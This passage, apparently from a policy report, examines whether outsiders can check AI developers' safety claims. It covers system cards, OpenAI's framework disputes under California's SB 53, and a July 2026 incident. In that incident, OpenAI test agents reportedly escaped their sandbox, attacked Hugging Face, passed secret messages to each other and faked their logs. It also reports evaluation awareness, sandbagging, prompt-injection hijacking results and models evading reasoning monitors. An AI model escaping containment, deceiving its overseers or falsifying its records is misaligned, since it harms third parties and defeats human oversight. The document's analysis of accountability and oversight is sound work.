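Developers have a good reason to keep test questions secret. Public questions could end up in a model's training data, and a high score might then reflect memorization rather than skill. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the Dyno tests partly because their sequences are unpublished. But this secrecy also prevents readers from checking the score.

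Even an outsider who had the test questions would need to know how the company ran the test. In the standard RNA test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing time. In a second version, it had 24 hours, twice as much text to work with, and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Its scores improved on every measure. A reader who saw only the first set of scores would underestimate what the model can do with more help.

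Small changes to a test's software can also affect scores. Anthropic recently updated its virology test that includes images. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair for gaps this small, so a reader should not make much of one model beating another by a few hundredths.

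The problem is greater in tests with people, because the result depends on how well they use the model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers. It also says that better prompting and tools partly fixed the weaknesses behind its CB-2 finding, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. A determined team with months to practise might get further than testers did in a few days, and the resident cannot judge how much further.

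### Which model the tests measured

A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called snapshots, along the way. It may also make a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Testers need this version because they can learn little about a model's weapons knowledge if it refuses to discuss weapons.

In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which participants in the human tests also generally used. The first statement may refer only loosely to the tests that follow. But read literally, the two passages conflict, and any careful reader can point that out without special access.

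The difference affects the CB-2 finding. Poor judgement and weak ideas kept the model below the threshold, and Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version showed both somewhat more than the final model does. The company says it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the mismatch modestly reduced its confidence. The resident can reasonably ask why Anthropic did not repeat the human tests on a version closer to the one it released. Anthropic says it is working on the problem for future tests.

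A product's name can also cover more than one model. Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in a coding task could hijack Fable 5.1, and the attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, because Fable's filters had passed them to it. No attack succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable answered itself. A customer can use the 9.26% figure to judge the product's safety, but it would mislead a researcher studying the new model.

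Outsiders who test Fable face the same difficulty and don't have Anthropic's records of which model replied. They also can't inspect the weights to confirm that today's model is the one the company tested in August. If their results differ from the card's, Anthropic can answer that they tested a different version or used different settings, and the outsiders would struggle to show otherwise.

### Models that recognize a test

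A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave unusually well because it expects to be graded, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sometimes a model writes about the test in its reasoning. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic looked for cases in which the model mentioned a grader that its instructions had not. At the start of one phase of training, the model did this in most of the longer coding tasks. By the end, it did so in about 5% of exercises related to alignment. Anthropic believes that in most of these cases the model did not try to exploit the grader.

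A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs of this unspoken awareness, as it had in earlier models. It found little sign of sandbagging. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Members of the public can't examine a model's internal activity, so they have to take a developer's findings about it on trust. They can compare what the model does in published tests with what it does for ordinary users, and a large difference would be worth raising. That difference would not prove the model had recognized the tests, because artificial scenarios differ from ordinary use in many other ways.

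### Judgements without a stated rule

Anthropic publishes the scale its experts used and many of their scores, but does not say what combination of results would have put Mythos 5.1 over the CB-2 threshold. A rating of 4 comes closest to the threshold's wording, but a reader cannot tell whether one such rating would have been enough or whether most of the experts would have had to agree. This could matter a great deal because the chemists' scores were split, with two at the level of a specialist and one at zero.

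*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another planning exercise in the next card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This card does not give one either, so outsiders can see the scores rise from card to card but cannot tell when the company should change its answer.

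Even when a system card reports a score, a reader can't always tell from it whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with the company's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model scored close to the test's maximum and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but if a test can't show that a model has crossed a threshold, a low score on it would not be very reassuring, and a reader could fairly ask for a better test before the next release.

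For AI research, Anthropic does set a numerical threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI, and it reports that it has not seen one. Critics can therefore dispute a measurement instead of making a general complaint about the company's judgement. In November, Mowshowitz rejected the corresponding finding for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not prove that Anthropic was wrong, since its central value is just under 2.

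### How other developers compare

Outsiders can also study system cards without testing any models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how open and verifiable their reporting is. Others have used OpenAI's cards to argue that the company broke its own framework.

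The broadest comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, the model itself, and what happens after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

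The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The fall partly reflects changes to the index, because the researchers added new indicators and companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The gap between companies in the same year is easier to interpret.

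Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the index, also helped write the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on transparency. He therefore has a stake in the idea that disclosure is worth requiring. But the indicators are public, so anyone who thinks they favour a particular kind of regulation can examine them one by one.

The index scores companies on how much they disclose, not on how safe their models are, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safeguards, and an outsider can't use a low score to show that a model is dangerous. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release and with what effects. A system card can include little about use after release and its effects if the developer publishes the card on the day of release and never updates it.

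## Complaints that OpenAI broke its own published framework

Outsiders can also use a system card as evidence against the company that published it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, did this in February and September 2026, when it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Both complaints are consistency objections based on documents that OpenAI had published. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act, so Midas could only publicize its findings.

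### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. A table in the framework defines each threshold and lists the associated risk and the safeguards OpenAI will require.

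OpenAI's framework lists protection against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment" among the safeguards for a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The concern is that a model skilled at hacking, used widely by OpenAI's staff, might sabotage their research or copy itself outside the company.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. A later passage says that OpenAI monitored staff use of the model asynchronously, so the monitoring could not interrupt the model to prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which the company has to show that its protections are sufficient.

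Midas concluded that OpenAI had gone ahead without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model, because it lacked *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In a system card note, OpenAI said it had recently realized that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

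| Point | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity level | High triggers the safeguards | OpenAI treats the model as High, as a precaution |
| Protection against misalignment | Must meet the High standard for large-scale internal use | Monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report |
| Long-range autonomy | Appears in the description of the risk, but not in the list of safeguards | Must be present before the safeguards apply |
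| Measuring long-range autonomy | Needs more research | OpenAI has no robust test and relies on substitutes |

### How well each reading fits the text

Midas's reading follows the words more closely. The list of safeguards contains a condition about the scale of internal use and none about autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out Midas's own case. At least one outsider had commented on the safeguard long before the dispute, in the April 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which noted that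 cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists claims the company could make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue the point in the report rather than treat a lack of autonomy as a reason not to write one. If the model did lack autonomy, the breach may have been fairly small, because OpenAI could perhaps have met the requirement by documenting the evidence. A spokesperson said that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews these reports, had agreed that the model showed no long-range autonomy.

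The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its reason for the safeguard, given in its description of the risk, depends partly on autonomy. It also calls the listed safeguards "guidelines" and says OpenAI chooses among protections by first identifying plausible routes to harm.

A separate table, on capabilities that need more research, also helps OpenAI's case a little. In the table's entry for long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the three areas. Taken alone, that sentence would cover every model rated High in biology, although the main table requires no such report for biology. The entry makes more sense if it applies only to models that have long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have intended the same condition for cybersecurity and failed to write it down.

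A court might therefore find enough ambiguity to excuse OpenAI, but someone who read the framework in January would have expected the safeguards. OpenAI explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the model, and Midas argued that it should have clarified the wording before the release. That seems right, because a promise offers little protection if the company can narrow it when it becomes inconvenient. But Midas relied on OpenAI's own admission that its monitoring fell short, and without it outsiders could not have made such a precise case.

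### A dispute about words becomes a dispute about facts

If OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it lacked robust tests for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Midas argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already ranked first on a measure of autonomous work.

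The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's behaviour in them suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges set by Irregular, a security company, which involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

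From this, an outsider can show that OpenAI's conclusion was uncertain, but not that it was wrong. Midas had objected that OpenAI acted inconsistently with its own framework. OpenAI's reply shifted the dispute to whether its conclusion was accurate, and settling that would have taken tests that nobody had yet developed.

OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, then argued that the February defence could no longer apply because these models had worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). These models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the episode strengthens the case for such safeguards but does not establish what OpenAI was required to do in February.

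OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra, its main new model in September, whenever the model acts as an agent, including in training and testing, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

### The framework of May 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and identified it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The document is also a public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice. It covers harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, whereas the Preparedness Framework uses "severe harm" only for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

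The new framework has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the first three.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
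| CBRN threats | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

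OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for this risk. It thinks monitoring a product after release may work better against the risk than testing a model beforehand.

### Three releases without tiers

The September complaint covered the June preview of GPT-5.6, its full release in July, and GPT-6 Astra. Midas alleged that OpenAI had not published a tier for any of them in any category, including loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework.

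OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

Whether this was a breach depends on what OpenAI had promised. The framework is looser than Forlini suggests when describing a commitment to give each model a tier in every category and to take particular measures at each tier. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and in the section on safeguards, it promises "appropriate" measures without linking any to a tier.

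Other passages are firmer. OpenAI says models covered by the framework go through pre-deployment tests to indicate whether they have reached a new tier, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. These passages come close to a promise to consider tiers internally, at least in the three categories that have them.

The promise to publish is weaker. OpenAI says it documents the results of its assessments in a model report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. A tier would be an obvious detail to include, but the framework doesn't promise it. The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework by leaving out the tiers is therefore weaker than the February complaint, which relied on an explicit requirement.

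Readers also lose little from the missing tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 nearly repeat those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so a careful reader can infer that they are at Tier 2 in both areas. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3.

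Readers can't make the same inference about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for the risk that people lose control of a model. It has thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is one part of that risk, and it lists deception and resistance to shutdown as subjects for research.

Midas has a better argument that doesn't depend on the word "tier". OpenAI says in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. Loss of control is among the catastrophic risks in SB 53, so if OpenAI made these estimates, it should have published at least a summary. If it made none, it departed from the process it described.

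OpenAI could answer that it did publish relevant findings. Its safety overview for Astra reported that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning when testers instructed them to. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than the main GPT-5.6 model to violate security and safety restrictions. These details about loss of control are useful, but they leave the overall assessment unclear. Tier 2 includes models that can reliably evade this kind of monitoring and also work at roughly the level of a human expert. The resident could reasonably ask whether OpenAI thinks Astra meets that description. She could not work out the answer herself, because the overview does not settle how reliable the evasion was.

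### Which of two frameworks binds

OpenAI has two frameworks, which makes it harder to tell when breaking a published commitment also breaks the law. In February Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and OpenAI reportedly defended itself by arguing about what the wording meant, not whether it was binding. In July, after OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

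The newer document has no equivalent of the safeguard at issue in February. It applies only "in some cases" to internal use, and it doesn't say that a High or Tier 2 cybersecurity model needs protection against misalignment. If the same events happened again, Midas could still accuse OpenAI of inconsistency but would find it harder to show a violation of SB 53.

It might argue that the binding framework incorporates the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and refers readers to the older one for more detail on how it governs deployment. But OpenAI also says that the older document covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. When it launched the new framework, OpenAI said it applied the "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal obligations, but it didn't list the commitments it had left out. A table showing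 which promises appear in both documents would clear up much of the confusion.

The older Preparedness Framework still has some legal importance, because SB 53's ban on false statements seems to cover it too. But OpenAI's September reply doesn't answer the complaint, because the company may have followed that framework perfectly and still have failed to follow the document the law requires it to follow.

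### Promises that nobody can show are broken

Outsiders could check several commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework, such as OpenAI's promise to publish a justification within 30 days of a material update. The safety commitments leave more to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't state those levels in a way outsiders could measure. It also says it "may" seek advice from external experts. OpenAI could therefore consult nobody, release a model that most experts considered dangerous, and still say it had kept both promises.

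Even wording that seems precise can be open to dispute. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Nolan reports that after the July breach, Johnston thought OpenAI's models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws the models had used might not have been severe enough to count.

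Midas has made similar allegations against other companies, which suggest that specific promises are easier to enforce in public. According to Gallagher, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. This happened before SB 53 came into force.

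The allegation against Google required more inference. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Midas asked for new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied. It later said that it had run additional ones and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible, but only Google can confirm it.

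Midas mainly complains that Anthropic changed its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Midas also objects that the company's SB 53 framework is much thinner than that policy. When Anthropic announced the framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it welcomed the flexibility the law gives developers in how they implement safety measures. Gallagher makes no allegation against Meta, but this doesn't prove better conduct, since a watchdog also has less to find when a company makes fewer or vaguer commitments.

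Two of the leading developers now keep a looser document for legal purposes alongside a more detailed voluntary one, as one would expect if SB 53 rewards vague commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also reports that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification.

None of this proves that the law caused the weakening. OpenAI's new framework came three months after the February complaint, but it also had to satisfy European rules, and the company kept its older framework. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is even harder to blame on SB 53, because the commitment was in a voluntary policy. Anthropic's explanations point to competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not believe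 Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Competition gives companies a reason to weaken their promises even without a law, and legal liability adds another.

### The attorney general's response

After the February complaint, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on, or even confirm or deny, any investigation. Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. Prosecutors often have good reasons not to discuss investigations, but Midas cannot tell whether the office rejected its argument, is still considering it or never examined it. Midas therefore still lacks a forum in Pettit's sense, and so far only OpenAI has replied to it publicly.

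In November 2026, four nonprofits tried another approach by suing five AI developers under California's unfair competition law. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control, not on the wording of the companies' frameworks.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that month over the July breach. The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

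## The Hugging Face breach as reported, published and subpoenaed

The lawsuit concerns an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Information about the attack could come from an incident report to the state, OpenAI's own publications or an official investigation. An outsider's picture of the attack would depend heavily on which of these she could read.

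### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and had put them in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there, and nobody seems to have told them to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known cyber incident that AI systems not yet available to the public carried out on their own.

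Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had conducted the whole attack. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted material on GitHub. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

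Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the breach, and for five days the public did not know whose agents were involved. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI could explain what the agents had been doing beforehand.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

OpenAI had to report the breach to the Office of Emergency Services only if it fell into one of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so an event outside California's definition is outside theirs too.

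| Category | Applied to the breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the harm was far below the required scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury |
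| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The most surprising category is loss of control, which the statute counts only if someone dies or is injured. Without a death or injury, a developer doesn't have to report losing control of its models under this category, however often it happens. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, and the attorney general uses the same phrase.

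OpenAI would have had to report the event under the remaining category, deception, only if it met every condition. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the event might meet some of the conditions but doubted that it met them all.

They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Drawing on METR's investigation, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to see faked logs as anything but an attempt to mislead their readers, although people may disagree about whether an AI agent can intend to deceive.

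The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. Their narrower reading of the exception fits the law's wording better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

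The hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They add that better autonomous hacking could make an AI agent's actions more consequential, but so could most improvements in a model's abilities.

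The condition could be read as concerning what the event reveals about future risk more than the damage it did. Hundreds of agents left a closed environment and attacked another company for days. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. On this reading, the breach was a small example of what the legislature was worried about. Both this reading and a decision by OpenAI to reject it would be reasonable, because the act sets no baseline for judging whether a risk has increased.

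State officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on the attack on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but neither remark shows which condition the office thought was missing. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

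The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sounded less sure about the law as a whole, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also called it "no secret" that, when the law passed, none of the companies' models had been dangerous enough to trigger a report. The legislature had therefore set the threshold for a future danger. The breach later alarmed many people but still seemed to fall below that threshold.

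A developer's report has to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI told the public more than that on 21 July, and the office would have kept any report confidential.

California requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, but KQED points out that no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public when its model causes one.

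### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI had no clear duty to report, so it decided how much to disclose. Its July announcement explained the purpose of the test, identified the models involved, disclosed that the filters were off, and described in general terms how the agents reached Hugging Face. The company said the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests.

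Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

OpenAI also said the July incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI was referring only to its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's account could easily conclude that no company's customers had been affected. Outsiders can correct that impression by reading Hugging Face's account, but many incidents will have no victim able or willing to publish one.

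These publications were much more informative than anything the law would have required, but they still left large gaps. In July, Arnold and Llerena collected questions from outsiders, including some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The table lists some of these questions alongside what later became public.

| Question in July | What OpenAI or others published by early September | What the attorney general alleged in November |
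|---|---|---|
| How did OpenAI find out? | Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests | OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face |
| Had there been earlier warnings? | OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May | OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | OpenAI promised a more isolated one | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous |
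| Had similar incidents occurred? | OpenAI had disclosed some others | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

Other questions concerned how strongly the instructions had pushed the models to succeed, and how far the safeguards on the tested models differed from those on public ones. The behaviour might be unusual if OpenAI had put the models under extreme pressure to get a high score, but customers might have more reason to worry about the agents they use if the instructions had been ordinary.

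The published record already supports an adequacy objection, because OpenAI's own account establishes that its containment failed and that this harmed another company. Without seeing OpenAI's logs, the resident can argue that nobody should test hacking with the filters off anywhere models can reach other people's computers. To argue that OpenAI was careless, she would need to know how strong the barriers were and how the company had interpreted the warnings in May. The outside investigators could not help her much because they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

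She could also raise a purpose objection. Nathan Calvin of Encode compared OpenAI with a produce company that health officials had linked to a food poisoning outbreak. The company withdrew its lettuce indefinitely during the investigation, even though nobody had confirmed that it was the source. OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and in Calvin's view it was admitting that it didn't know how to prevent a repeat. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can remove lettuce from shops at once, while an AI developer may need further tests to find out what went wrong. But it raises the question of whether the testing should have gone on at all, which a risk report will not settle. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training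 its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Whether six days was long enough depends on what the company learned during the pause.

Voluntary disclosure also treats companies unevenly. Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. By September Meta had disclosed incidents too. Outsiders who rank companies by the number of incidents they have published might therefore only be measuring how open each company is.

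### What the attorney general's investigation added

Other officials wanted more than OpenAI had published. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). That demand protects evidence but doesn't make it public. Members of Congress asked for key records, with little success, and the European Union's AI Office also had questions.

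Even officials sometimes got basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but by OpenAI's account it had not released that model. The word may just be loose drafting, but a company can use a mistake like this to dismiss an otherwise sound complaint.

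California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint's main new allegation is that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

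If the 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had kept at least 53 incidents from the public. An outsider who had read everything OpenAI published would have counted 27 and had no reason to suspect that the true number was about three times as high.

But the figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, which pleads its facts "based on information and belief", and no court has tested it. It also depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and an agent that attacks a hospital could each count as one incident. OpenAI may have published the 27 most serious cases and left out dozens of trivial ones, or it may have left out some that would have caused alarm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the three other nonprofits that sued five developers in November use a much wider count. They write in their complaint that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands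 of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Without a shared definition, none of these totals can show whether one company is safer than another or whether the problem is growing.

Bonta alleges that, despite a subpoena, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta as writing that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency.

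This allegation also deserves some caution, because less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena of 30 September and the lawsuit, and companies often argue for longer than that about what they must hand over. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. But if the allegation is right, the state's chief law officer could not get a full list of incidents even with legal power to demand records, and the resident, who has no such power, would have no chance of getting one.

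### The legal grounds

The state relies on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) sets out the state's claims. The state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about the safety of its models and of acting unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. It also treats the agents' deceptions, such as using false identities to enter other organizations' systems, as fraudulent acts by the company. The nuisance claim covers the break-ins. Bonta's office argued in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect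 itself from OpenAI's experiments.

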